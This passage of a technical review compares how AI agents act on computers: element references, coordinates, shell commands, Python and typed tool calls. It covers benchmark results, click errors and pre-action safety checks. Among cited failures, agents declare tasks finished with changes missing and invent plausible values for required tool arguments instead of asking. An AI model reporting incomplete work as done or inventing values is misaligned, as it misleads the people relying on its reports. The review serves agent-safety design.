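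An agent can refer to elements only if the application supplies a list of them. A browser keeps a tree of everything on a page, called the DOM, and derives a smaller accessibility tree from it for software such as screen readers. The accessibility tree gives each element a role, such as "button", and a label, such as "Pay now". As *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) explains, the harness attaches an identifier to each element, and the model uses that identifier in a command such as `click [1582]`.

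The list can include elements that are not on the screen. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) gives the example of a button further down the page, which an agent using screenshots might have to scroll to find. But the list can lack elements that are visible. *Probe to Act* (2026) describes agents that rely on element trees as brittle when a target is defined by its appearance or is missing from the parsed page. If a page shows "Pay now" as part of an image, the list may have no numbered element for it.

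Numbered marks combine the two methods. The harness draws a numbered box around each element on the screenshot, and the model replies with a number. The model can then use the page's appearance without estimating coordinates. The boxes usually come from the element tree, so anything missing from the tree has no mark. If there is no tree, a program that detects controls in an image can supply the boxes, but it will miss some controls and mark some things that aren't controls.

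Some agents can use more than one method. NorthCUA's agent can click either a point or an element, and Tactile uses accessibility actions or mouse events depending on the target.

### How much the method affects success

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same 2,910 short web tasks with each method. Typical tasks were moving a slider or filtering one of several tables. The figures are percentages of tasks completed within 20 steps.

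| Model | Element tree | Numbered marks | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 77.0% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 74.7% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7% | 73.5% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1% | 78.5% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0% | 54.4% | 50.5% |

GPT-5 mini lost 34 points when it had to use coordinates, but GPT-5.4 did slightly better with them. Marks did worse than the element tree for every model, and worse than bare coordinates for both GPT-5.4 models. Guan and colleagues suggest that marks add clutter, and that this outweighs their benefit for models that can already locate things in a picture.

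Moderate clutter on the page itself also lowered success, by 14.3 points with coordinates and 0.2 points with the element tree. GPT-5.4 did better with coordinates on uncluttered pages (86.1% of tasks completed, versus 81.6% with the tree) but better with the tree on moderately cluttered ones (82.3% versus 72.6%). The pages use well-known component libraries, so their element trees are probably cleaner than those of many real sites.

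In the element-tree condition, the model received the page's text as well as the identifiers, so the comparison mixes what the model could see with how it named its target. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the two. It tested agents on 152 tasks in Android apps. In one condition, the model chose its action from a screenshot, and the coordinates came from the app's element tree. In the other, the model had to supply the coordinates as well.

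| Model | Coordinates from the tree | Coordinates from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with interruptions | 68.4% | 41.3% |
| AgentCPM-GUI | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| AgentCPM-GUI, with interruptions | 27.0% | 19.7% |

Without the tree, Gemini's success rate fell by almost 35 points, so the model could often pick the right element but not locate it on the screen. The interruptions were events such as battery warnings, permission requests and app crashes. AgentCPM-GUI, a much smaller model trained to operate phone screens, lost only 3 points without interruptions and 7 with them. Training can therefore remove much of the difficulty, and newer general models seem to have less of it. In Guan and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash did only 4 points worse with coordinates than with the tree.

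Even trained models depend on how the page looks. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 7 billion parameters on ordinary web pages and on the same pages at 70% zoom. Accuracy was 3 to 8 points lower at 70% zoom, which would not change an element's identifier. Accuracy fell by 27 to 56 points when the instruction described the target by its surroundings, as in "click the button above 'Email'". The difficulty there is in choosing the target, and a list of elements might not help, because it gives little information about which elements are above others.

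Some actions are hard to express as a command on an element. Guan and colleagues also tested Browser-Use, an agent framework with a rich set of element commands, and it had the highest overall success rate for every model. But on tasks such as dragging cards between columns, it averaged 30%, compared with 57% for coordinates, because its commands couldn't reproduce a real drag. The ordinary element-tree condition reached 72% on these tasks, so the problem was the framework's commands, not element references in general.

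### Where wrong clicks land

Wrong clicks all count the same in a success rate, but their consequences differ. A click on an empty margin usually does nothing, while a click on "Pay now" instead of "Review details" can start a payment. Other wrong clicks can delete files or send confidential information to the wrong person.

In *ConClick*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at where models' clicks land when they miss the target. They collected 161,640 clicks from 10 models on five datasets. Each example had a screenshot, an instruction and the correct target. They used a detection program to find the icons and pieces of text in each screenshot, and recorded whether each miss landed on one of them or on the background.

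Depending on the dataset, between 74 and 88% of missed clicks hit another element. If the models had clicked at random outside the target, the typical figure would have been between 23 and 39%. Most of the wrong elements were outside a box three times the target's width and height, so many of these errors look like a wrong choice of element rather than poor aim.

A harness that accepts coordinates rarely rejects a misplaced click, because nearly every point on the screen is valid. If the click lands on the wrong active control, that control is activated and no error is reported.

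The 74 to 88% range probably overstates how many misses have an effect, because the detected elements include plain text, and clicking a heading usually does nothing. The same is true of the random clicks, so the contrast between the two still holds. The labels also seem mostly reliable. Two people checked 100 of the clicks labelled as off-target and agreed with the label on 92. Gemini 3.5 Flash reviewed 500 clicks on wrong elements and classified 94% as real errors rather than mistakes in the dataset or cases where either element would do.

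In 55 to 79% of the examples that at least two models got wrong, several models chose the same wrong element. Asking a second model to confirm a click may therefore catch fewer errors than one would expect from its accuracy.

A more accurate model can also click wrong elements more often. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a dataset of screenshots from professional software, GUI-Libra-8B clicked correctly 54.8% of the time and UI-TARS-1.5-7B 49.7%. But GUI-Libra clicked a wrong element 38.2% of the time, compared with 33.0% for UI-TARS, which clicked the background more often.

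Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 4,292 pairs of a correct target and an element that other models had mistaken for it, rewarding the model for ranking the correct target higher. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 54.7% to 66.0%, and clicks on wrong elements fell from 33.8% to 30.3% of all clicks. So 3.5 of the 11.3 points gained came from fewer clicks on wrong elements, and the rest came from fewer clicks on the background. About 89% of the remaining misses hit another element, up from 75%. Accuracy can therefore improve much faster than safety, although on another dataset, OSWorld-G, most of the gain did come from fewer clicks on wrong elements.

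All ten models in the error analysis are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and each clicked once on a fixed picture. Larger models that can look again at an unexpected screen probably make fewer lasting mistakes, but the study doesn't show whether their missed clicks are more likely or less likely to land on another element.

### Poor aim and wrong choices

Clicking by element reference removes errors of aim because the model doesn't have to estimate a point on the screen. How much that helps depends on how many wrong clicks are errors of aim. In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) used a language model as a judge to look for cases in which an agent's reasoning named the right target but its click missed. With GPT-5.4-mini as the agent, the rate was 70% on the web tasks in WebForge and 27.5% on the desktop tasks in OSWorld. Choi and colleagues attribute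 the difference to the many small, closely packed targets on web pages.

An agent that selects page elements from a list can still choose the wrong one. One of Guan and colleagues' pages has three similar tables, called Orders, Invoices and Payouts, each with its own "Apply" button. In an element list, these may appear as three buttons with the same label and different numbers. An agent that has to filter the invoices can pick the wrong button, and the harness will click it without reporting an error. An agent can also fail after finding the right element. In about a fifth of the failed runs that Guan and colleagues classified by rule, it found the right slider or meter but couldn't set it to the right value.

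In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared how the two kinds of agent fail. They made 519 tasks on seven websites harder by adding a realistic complication to each, such as decoy records or a slow server. Six agents read the page as text, and three saw only screenshots.

| How the run failed | Agents reading page text | Agents seeing screenshots |
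|---|---|---|
| Agent declared the task finished with a change missing | 75% | 42% |
| Agent got stuck, usually repeating one action | 7% | 57% |
| Agent did the task but also changed something it shouldn't have | 18% | under 1% |

The last row doesn't establish an advantage for screenshots, although its figures seem to favour them. A run counts there only if the agent made every required change, which the screenshot agents rarely did. If a screenshot agent changed the wrong record and left the task unfinished, the run appears in another row. The two groups also used different harnesses.

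The complication with the largest effect was a server response that looked successful when the server had saved nothing. The agents reading page text failed 70% of these runs. Even an agent that pressed the right "Save" button by its exact identifier would need to reload the record to check that the change was saved.

### When the page changes before the click

Suppose the invoice page loads a banner 60 units high while the model is planning to click "Review details". Both buttons move down, which puts "Pay now" at (640, 312), where "Review details" was. A click at those coordinates would start a payment, but a click that refers to the "Review details" element would still reach the right button.

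Jiang and colleagues, whose binding condition describes this kind of error, tested 10 open-source browser agents on 14 cases. Nine cases used pages built for the study, and five used live websites, including the home pages of eBay and Amazon. In each case, the page changed after the agent looked at it but before the agent acted. Such changes are common on ordinary sites, but an attacker could also cause them deliberately.

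In five cases, the layout changed, for example because a rotating display moved on to the next advertisement or a subscription notice covered a link. Seven agents clicked by coordinates, and all seven failed in all five cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, acted on elements and failed in none. Their actions reached the intended element if it was still on the page, and otherwise typically failed without hitting anything else.

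One of the seven, Midscene, reads the page's structure but clicks by screen coordinates, and it did no better than agents that see only screenshots. The other three were protected by how their commands named the target rather than by the information they had about the page.

Element numbers can still point to the wrong element if the harness assigns them by order on the page. Suppose the new banner has a "Dismiss" button, which becomes element 13. Like line numbers after an insertion, the later numbers shift, so "Pay now" goes from 13 to 14 and "Review details" from 14 to 15. If the model chose `click [14]` to review the details and the harness looks it up in the new list, the click starts the payment. The harness can prevent this by keeping each number tied to its original element or by rejecting numbers from an old list.

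All ten agents failed all seven cases in which the information on the page changed. In one case, the agent had to buy a plane ticket if it cost no more than $600. The price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning, and it bought the ticket anyway. The click reached the button the agent had chosen, but the price was now over the limit.

They also failed both cases in which something expired, such as a one-time login code. These failures are less dangerous, because the server rejects an old code and the agent can request another. But an agent that always takes longer to plan than the code lasts may retry forever.

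Some of the failures are much less serious than overspending on a ticket. In two of the live cases, the agent had to report the current price of Apple shares or Bitcoin, and its answer counted as wrong if the price had changed since it looked. Jiang and colleagues chose pages that change during planning, so their study shows what happens after a change but not how often agents encounter one.

### Watching the page while the model plans

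Jiang and colleagues propose a pre-action check that compares the page with the one the model saw. It works as follows.

1. When the harness captures the page, it starts two monitors that browsers already provide. One records added or removed elements, changed text, and changes to properties that affect what a control does, such as whether it is disabled. The other records changes in the size of visible elements.
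2. The monitors run while the model plans.
3. Just before acting, the harness looks at the records. If they are empty, it carries out the action.
4. If they contain any change, it cancels the action and alerts the user.

They added this check to a sample agent from OpenAI that had failed all 14 cases, then ran each case 10 times, counting it as a failure if the agent went wrong in any run. Without the check, all 14 cases failed again. Adding a warning about page changes to the agent's instructions made no difference, because the agent still chose its action from an old view of the page. With the check, no case failed. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per action, compared with the 5 to 15 seconds a model typically takes to plan.

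The page can still change between the check and the click. Jiang and colleagues measured this window at about 0.13 seconds. If planning is equally likely to take any length of time between 10 and 15 seconds, a page change timed to fall in that range has about a 2.6% chance (0.13 ÷ 5) of landing in the window. The change landed there in two of 1,000 trials when its time was fixed, and in three of 1,000 when its time was random. The measured rate is about a tenth of the calculated one, probably because real planning times vary more than the calculation assumes.

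An agent can avoid the wrong action and still fail to finish the task. Stopping is the right outcome when the ticket price rises, but when a login code expires, stopping doesn't make the agent any faster, so the next code may expire too.

False alarms are a more serious problem. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure how often they occur, but they acknowledge that many sites change often for harmless reasons, such as refreshing advertisements, which can cause needless pauses. If a display rotates every 5 seconds and the model takes 10 seconds to plan each action, the monitors could record a change before every action, and the agent would never click. A single hash for a whole file has the same weakness, because fixing a typo in a distant comment blocks the edit.

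A narrower check would look only at what the action depends on. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept a click with a condition attached, such as that the target's identity and position haven't changed, and perform the click only if the condition holds. Like a compare-and-swap operation, this would check and act in one step, so it would also remove the 0.13-second window. For the ticket, the condition would have to include the price. The agent would therefore need to tell the browser what its decision was based on, and it could leave something out.

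They also suggest that the browser briefly hold one part of the page still while the click takes effect. Neither feature exists in current browsers.

### Comparing screenshots on the desktop

Monitors inside a web page can't detect a system notification or another program's window. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* proposes a check for the whole desktop. The harness takes a new screenshot just before each click and compares it with the one the model used. It cancels the click in any of three situations:

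- The square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click looks different, with a similarity score below 0.92.
- More than 0.2% of the pixels elsewhere on the screen have changed.
- A new window has opened with a word such as "alert" or "warning" in its title.

Each comparison can detect changes that another misses. A window that appears exactly over the target may leave the rest of the screen unchanged, while a notification in the corner doesn't affect the area around the click. The check stopped every click in 180 trials in which another program put something new on the screen. It took less than 0.1 seconds and raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials.

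Finding no false alarms in 30 trials doesn't establish that they are rare. The true rate could still be almost 10% per action, which would interrupt a task of 50 actions about five times. The thresholds also suit a quiet screen. The 0.2% threshold came from a clean Ubuntu desktop, where less than 0.05% of the pixels changed each second. On a display of 1920 by 1080 pixels, 0.2% is about 4,100 pixels, or a square 64 pixels wide, and a video or an animated advertisement would easily change more than that.

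When a web page changed without looking any different, the check cancelled only one click in 45 trials, and an unrelated animation triggered that cancellation. No comparison of screenshots could detect these changes, so the study recommends adding a check of the page's structure.

| | Page monitors (Jiang and colleagues) | New screenshot (*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*) |
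|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Inside a web page | Anywhere on the desktop |
| What it can't detect | Other windows and notifications | Changes that leave the picture the same |
| Wrong actions prevented | In all 14 cases | In all 180 trials with a visible change |
| Added delay per action | Under 0.05 s | Under 0.1 s |
| False alarms | Not measured | None in 30 trials |

A harness for browser agents could run both checks, adding about 0.15 seconds to each action, but each check would produce its own false alarms. Instead of cancelling the pending click, the harness could re-aim it, as in Chen and Wang's moving-balloon task. This works when the harness can tell where the target has moved and only the target's position has changed.

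Neither check helps when the model picks the wrong point on a page that doesn't change. All the misses Zhang and colleagues collected were of this kind because each model clicked on a fixed screenshot. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* describes an earlier proposal that compares a picture of the click target with a collection of approved targets, but someone has to build and maintain that collection for every deployment.

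Where an element tree exists, a less demanding check would be to make the agent quote the label of its target, as in `click(640, 312) "Review details"`. The harness would look up the element at that point and refuse the click if its label were different. This would tie the coordinates to the page's content, much as a hash ties a line number to the text of the line. It would stop a badly aimed click on "Pay now", or one that lands there because a banner has moved the buttons. It wouldn't distinguish between three buttons labelled "Apply", and if a model mistook "Pay now" for the right button, it would quote "Pay now" and pass the check.

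## Shell commands, program code and typed tool calls

A single shell command can do much more than a typical click, such as delete ten thousand files. Agents that work without a screen usually act by typing commands into a shell (the text interface to an operating system), writing a program for the harness to run, or calling named tools with typed arguments, such as `send_invoice(customer=4182)`. An agent can often do the same job in any of these ways, but they differ in how much damage a mistake can do and how much the harness can check beforehand.

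### Deleting old logs in three ways

Suppose a server is running out of disk space, and its owner asks an agent to delete the website's log files older than 30 days. The logs are in `/srv/web/logs`. The parent folder, `/srv/web`, also holds the website's code and customers' uploads.

In a shell, the agent could send one line:

```
find /srv/web/logs -type f -mtime +30 -delete
```

The `find` program searches the folder and everything below it for files last changed more than 30 days ago, and deletes them. The agent could also write a short Python program:

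```
import time
from pathlib import Path

cutoff = time.time() - 30 * 24 * 3600
for path in Path("/srv/web/logs").rglob("*"):
    if path.is_file() and path.stat().st_mtime < cutoff:
        path.unlink()
```

Or it could call a tool that someone has built for the purpose:

```
delete_logs(site="web", older_than_days=30)
```

The tool's author has already decided where each site keeps its logs. The tool accepts only the names of known sites and a whole number of days, 14 or more.

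Suppose the agent leaves `/logs` off the end of the path. The shell command deletes every file under `/srv/web` that nobody has changed for 30 days, which probably includes most of the code and nearly all the uploads. It prints nothing, just as it does when the path is correct. The Python program does the same damage. With `delete_logs`, the agent can't make this mistake, because the call doesn't include a path.

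| Mistake | Shell or Python | `delete_logs` |
|---|---|---|
| Path stops at `/srv/web` | Deletes old code and uploads | Impossible to write |
| Age test reversed | Deletes recent logs, keeps old ones | Impossible to write |
| 3 days instead of 30 | Deletes almost four weeks of logs too many | Refuses, because the minimum is 14 |
| 20 days instead of 30 | Deletes ten days of logs too many | Deletes ten days of logs too many |
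| Wrong site | Deletes the wrong site's logs | Deletes the wrong site's logs |

The tool doesn't prevent every error, but the worst it can do is delete logs. The harness can also check the two arguments against a rule before running the tool. To check the shell command or the program as thoroughly, the harness would have to work out which files the text selects, and in general the only sure way to do that is to run the part that selects them.

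A program can include its own checks. The agent could add a line that stops the program if any selected file's name doesn't end in `.log`. This would catch the shortened path even though the same model wrote both the path and the check. But programs can also fail halfway. If this one reaches a file it has no permission to delete, it stops with an error that makes it look as if nothing was deleted, even though all the files before it are gone.

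The `delete_logs` tool is limited to what its author foresaw. If the owner wants to keep any log that mentions last week's break-in, the agent can add that condition to the shell command or the program, but the tool has no argument for it.

### SWE-agent's purpose-built commands

In 2024, Yang and colleagues compared a plain shell with purpose-built commands. Guo and colleagues credit them with being the first to show empirically that an agent's interface matters. Yang's team gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 issues from the SWE-bench collection and changed one part of the interface at a time. Some versions included a worked example of solving an issue.

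| Interface | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Plain shell, no demonstration | 7.3% |
| Plain shell, with demonstration | 11.0% |
| SWE-agent without its edit command | 10.3% |
| SWE-agent with the edit command but no linter | 15.0% |
| SWE-agent, no demonstration | 16.3% |
| SWE-agent, complete | 18.0% |

Yang and colleagues report that SWE-agent solved 18.0% of issues and the plain shell 7.3%, a gain of 10.7 percentage points. In that comparison, SWE-agent had a demonstration and the plain-shell agent didn't. The gain was 7.0 points when both had one and 9.0 when neither did.

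The linter checked each edit for serious mistakes such as broken syntax. If it found any, the harness discarded the edit and asked the agent to try again. This raised the score by 3 points, or nine issues, so chance could explain part of the gain. Like other syntax checks, the linter couldn't catch a misplaced edit that left valid code.

Extra commands didn't always help. Adding a search command that showed matches one at a time lowered the success rate from 15.7% to 12.0%. Agents tended to look through every match, which used up their budget. With a search command that listed all the matches briefly, the success rate was 18.0%.

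About half of the runs had at least one refused edit. An agent starting an edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually getting one accepted, but after a single failure the chance fell to 57.2%. Failing may not have made the agent worse, since difficult edits are more likely to fail repeatedly, but the figures do show that a model of that generation didn't always recover from a clean failure. Yang and colleagues had a language model sort the unsolved issues by cause, and it attributed 23.4% of them to repeated failed edits.

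These figures are out of date. In the earlier test of Claude Opus 5 on 45 tasks, removing the editing tools changed the number of tasks it passed by at most one.

### Six interfaces with the same powers

SWE-agent's commands gave the model both new feedback and a new way to act, so it is hard to tell which helped. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the agent's powers the same and vary only how the interface presented them. They ran three models on 65 programming issues with six interfaces, ten times each, for a total of 11,700 runs.

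One of the six interfaces was a plain shell. Another added four simple tools to the shell, for searching, viewing part of a file, replacing a quoted string and creating a file. A third replaced the shell with Python programs. The other three each added one tool to the shell, either a search tool that took questions in plain English, a notepad, or a list for tracking hypotheses.

For each model, all six interfaces solved a similar share of the issues. The simple tools did make success more consistent, which Xu and colleagues measured with a statistic called pass^k. If an agent solves an issue in c of n runs, then

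pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The result is the share of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Suppose an agent solves one issue in all ten runs and never solves another. Its average success rate is 50%, and its average pass^5 is also 50%. If it instead solves each issue in five runs out of ten, its success rate is still 50%, but its pass^5 is only 1 in 252, or 0.4%. An owner who needs to rely on the agent would much prefer the first pattern.

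The table gives pass^9, averaged over the 65 issues.

| Model | Shell only | Shell with simple tools | Python only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 0.020 | 0.094 | 0.002 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.266 | 0.280 | 0.249 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.252 | 0.283 | 0.252 |

Xu and colleagues report that simple tools improved consistency "by up to 4.7×". That figure comes from Qwen3Coder-30B, the weakest of the three models, whose score rose from 0.020 to 0.094. With ten runs, an issue adds 1 to the total if the agent solved it every time, 0.1 if it failed once, and nothing otherwise. The rise is therefore equivalent to solving about five more of the 65 issues in every run. When they increased the runs to 30, the scores were 0.027 and 0.087, a ratio of 3.2. The improvement therefore seems real, but the multiple is large mainly because the starting score is so small. The other two models gained only 0.014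 and 0.031.

The simple tools probably helped the weakest model, Qwen3Coder-30B, by preventing errors in operating its environment. With only a shell, it made about three such errors per run. The simple tools cut broken edits from 1.64 to 0.19 per run and malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. The stronger models made at most about half an error per run with only a shell, so they had less to gain.

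Commands with a wrong target, by contrast, rose from 0.52 to 0.97 per run. Xu and colleagues suggest that the simple tools check their arguments more strictly and so report mistakes that a shell command might have missed. If so, some failures that would have been silent were reported instead. But their examples of these errors, such as a path to a file that doesn't exist, are mostly ones that software can detect, so the count gives little information about valid commands that changed the wrong file.

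Python was the most efficient interface. Xu and colleagues report that it took 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens than the shell. Their breakdown by model gives smaller reductions in steps: 40% for Qwen3Coder-30B (from 77 to 46), 28% for Kimi K2.5 (from 65 to 47) and 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (from 80 to 55). Python needs fewer steps because one program can combine several operations. The harness resends the whole history to the model at every step, so fewer steps also mean much less text to read.

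Those savings also reduce safety. An agent that searches, edits and deletes in one program doesn't see the search results before it deletes, and the harness has fewer chances to step in. On the other hand, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rewrite the same file several times in the shell before testing it, and did this much less in Python, where it could edit and test in one step. Qwen3Coder-30B, however, lost almost all of its consistent successes when it used Python.

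Simple tools had the opposite effect on token use for the stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 often combined several operations in one shell command, and splitting them up increased the text they read by 20%. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) compared a command line with typed tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Even for the same model and environment, the typed tools used more tokens on some tasks and fewer on others.

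### Checking a shell command before it runs

A harness can't easily predict everything a shell command will do, but it can check whether the command is well formed. Althoubi built a pre-action check with three parts:

1. Ask the shell to parse the command without running it, and refuse it if the syntax is broken.
2. Look up the program's name, and refuse the command if no such program is installed.
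3. Compare each option, such as `-delete`, with the options listed in the program's help text.

Althoubi tested the check on 9,930 commands for 482 programs. A fifth were valid examples from a human-written collection. The rest were the same kind of command with a deliberate error, split equally among four types: broken syntax, a nonexistent program, an invalid long option and an invalid short option. The check caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. It typically took less than 3 milliseconds.

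The syntax and program-name checks use the shell itself, so they never flagged a valid command. They caught every syntax and program-name error, which made up half of all the errors because Althoubi had created equal numbers of each kind. In real use, that share would depend on which mistakes models make. The option check caught 91.6% of invalid options. It also caused all the false alarms, because help texts often leave out options that work.

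A 10% false alarm rate would be a nuisance in practice. If an agent sent 1,000 commands and 50 were invalid, the check would catch about 48 of those but also flag 95 of the 950 valid ones, so two alarms in three would be false. Althoubi reduced the rate to 7.0% by not judging the most ambiguous options, those with one dash and several letters. This caught just as many errors, but only because the benchmark had no errors of that type. Althoubi's more practical suggestion is to block a command only when it fails one of the two exact checks, and to give a warning when an option looks wrong.

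Many of these invalid commands would have failed harmlessly anyway. The check is most useful when one line contains several commands, as here:

```
zpi old-logs.zip *.log; rm *.log
```

The agent meant to pack the logs into an archive with `zip` and then delete the originals, but it typed `zpi`. The shell reported that it couldn't find that program, then ran the next command and deleted the logs. A harness that looked up every program name before running any of the line would have refused the whole line.

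None of the three checks would stop the `find` command with the shortened path, because its syntax is correct and the program and its options exist.

### What a schema guarantees

A typed tool comes with a schema, a description of the arguments it accepts. The schema gives each argument's name and type, states whether it is required, and may limit its values. A shop's refund tool might have this one:

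| Argument | Type | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| `customer_id` | Whole number | Required |
| `amount` | Number | Required, from 0 to 500 |
| `reason` | Text | "damaged", "late" or "other" |

The harness can use the schema to reject a refund of 5,000, a missing customer number or a misspelt argument name. A rejected call has no effect, and the error message can identify exactly what the model needs to fix.

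If an agent should refund customer 4182 but writes 4128, the call still fits the schema, so the tool refunds the wrong person and reports success. *Gecko* (2026), a simulator for testing tool calls, separates syntactic errors, which violate the schema, from semantic errors, which fit the schema but contain an inappropriate value. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) has a category similar to semantic errors for calls in which the agent swapped two people's identities, used the wrong date or made up a value.

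Current models get the form of a tool call right far more often than the values of its arguments. *Agent Seer* (2026), which generates test scenarios and their tool calls from tool specifications, scored the arguments of its calls and found only 42% of records perfect. It sorted the rest by their worst fault.

| Worst fault in the arguments | Records |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate value | 223 |
| Irrelevant argument | 44 |
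| Wrong format | 35 |
| Wrong type | 31 |
| Missing argument | 16 |
| Wrong name | 11 |

About 62% of the faulty records mainly had inaccurate values, while only 12% mainly had a wrong type or name. Many of the inaccurate values were for optional arguments with unclear meanings, and most records got partial credit. These faults are therefore often less serious than refunding the wrong customer.

Requiring an argument can encourage a model to invent its value. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes an earlier study in which users left out information that a tool needed, and the models tended to make up a plausible value instead of asking for it. Schema validation rejects an empty required field but accepts an invented customer number in the right format.

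Agents seldom recover once a tool has accepted a wrong value. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) intercepted the first tool call in a task and changed one argument to a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London in a weather request. Gurram ran each task with and without the change, using seven models and simulated tools. The share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5% over 1,085 pairs of runs. In many of those runs, though, the agent had called no tool or had sent a call that failed for another reason. In the 376 pairs where every call in the altered run went through, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

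Of the tasks in those 376 pairs that agents answered correctly without the change, they got two-thirds wrong with it. Across all the pairs, the most common reason for failure was that the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. The test was hard because the agents had usually written the correct value themselves and had no reason to suspect that the harness had changed it. The models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, were also old. The figures therefore measure how far a wrong value spreads after it gets through, not how often current agents produce one.

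Reviewers can miss these errors too, because an answer that gives Manchester's temperature for London looks fine unless they check where the number came from. Gurram had three language models judge the same answers against descriptions of the tasks. The changed argument raised the error rate by only 2.5 points when the models judged the answers, compared with 22 points when a program checked the calls and the values.

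A customer number, like a line number, gives the harness no way to confirm the target. A tool could also require the customer's surname and refuse the refund if the two didn't match. This would catch the wrong number, 4128, unless both customers had the same surname. The harness could also reject any customer number that hadn't appeared in an earlier search result, which would stop invented numbers but not a number copied from the wrong row. As with quoted button labels, neither check would help if the agent had chosen the wrong customer from the start.

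### Calling a program directly or using its screen

Many programs that people use through a screen also have an application programming interface (API), a set of operations that other software can call directly. An API call has named arguments that a harness can check, while a click has only a position or an element. Despite this advantage, agents did better with APIs in some comparisons on the same tasks and worse in others.

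*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) had agents shop on the same websites through different interfaces. Agents that used an API or searched an index of the sites' content had F1 scores 9 points higher on average than agents that browsed the pages. F1 combines the share of the correct answers that an agent found with the share of its answers that were correct. In *MCPWorld* (2025), by contrast, agents completed 70.7% of tasks through the screen alone, 53.2% through typed tools alone and 75.1% with both.

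The choice of tasks explains some of the disagreement. On phones, *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found that every command-line agent beat every screen agent and that the command-line agents took about half as many steps. But its 45 tasks suited a command line, such as filtering a long list by several conditions or combining data from several apps. *OpenComputer* (2026) kept 343 desktop tasks that an agent could do through either the command line or the screen, and the screen agents succeeded more often on them. The command-line agent was faster, at 141 seconds per task compared with 288 for the quicker of the two screen agents.

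Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, studied why agents can do worse with direct commands. They adapted tasks from *OpenComputer*, so their results aren't fully independent of it, and tested agents on 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs. Some agents used only the screen, while others had to use a fixed set of commands for each program and weren't allowed to bypass them by editing the program's files.

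| Model | Through the screen | Through the fixed commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | – | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |

The main trouble was that the commands didn't cover enough. Zhou and colleagues found that the commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions the tasks tested for. After they repaired the gaps, the best success rate with commands rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, well above the best screen agent's. They used the tests to find the gaps, so 69.3% is closer to an upper limit than to what a developer writing commands in advance would achieve.

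In a sample of 80 failures with the original commands, 93.8% came from missing commands or from commands that didn't work as documented. Commands that don't work as documented are worse for safety, because an agent can follow the instructions exactly and still produce a wrong file. Agents also had to supply details that the graphical interface normally fills in, such as the default name of a new object, and sometimes made up wrong ones. Direct commands thus replaced some errors in finding buttons with errors in the values agents supplied.

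When the available operations are the same, how a model issues them seems to make little difference to its success. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, gave the same models the same operations through a screen and through a text API. They tested the models on four sets of tasks, such as finding a way through a simulated building and picking out objects in a video. The models scored 1.3 and 1.4 points higher with the screen on two sets, and 1.2 and 4.0 points higher with the API on the other two. Aggarwal and Welleck also cite evidence that the gap between screen and API has narrowed as models have improved.

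These studies all measured whether the agent completed the task, but none counted how often it changed something it shouldn't have, so they can't settle which method is safer. If success rates are converging, though, a developer gives up less task success by choosing the method that is easier to check.

### Narrow tools beside a broad one

A narrow tool limits damage only if the agent can't get the same effect another way. Suppose `delete_logs` runs correctly, but old database backups in another folder keep the disk nearly full. An agent with only this tool must report that it can't free any more space, while one that also has a shell can delete the backups and may choose the wrong ones.

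When Yang and colleagues removed SWE-agent's edit command, the model improvised by running `sed` substitutions and overwriting whole files from the shell. Both can have unintended effects, and neither displays the changed file afterwards. The agent was still just as able to edit files, but it lost the linter and the feedback. Xu and colleagues' simple tools improved consistency but did not limit what a mistake could affect, because their agents also kept the full shell.

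Telling the agent not to use the broader tool is a weak safeguard because it works only if the model follows the instruction. Zhou and colleagues relied on instructions to stop their agents from editing files directly, which is reasonable in an experiment.

A firmer limit is to restrict the shell itself. The server's owner could run the agent under an account that can change files only in `/srv/web/logs`. The `find` command with the shortened path would then get a "permission denied" error for each code file and upload, and would delete only old logs. The owner wouldn't have to foresee every command the agent might need. But the account wouldn't protect the logs themselves, and a reversed age test would still delete the recent ones and keep the old ones. A typed tool can rule out that error, so it makes sense to build one for operations that are frequent or would do serious harm if done wrong,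 and to leave the rest to a restricted shell.

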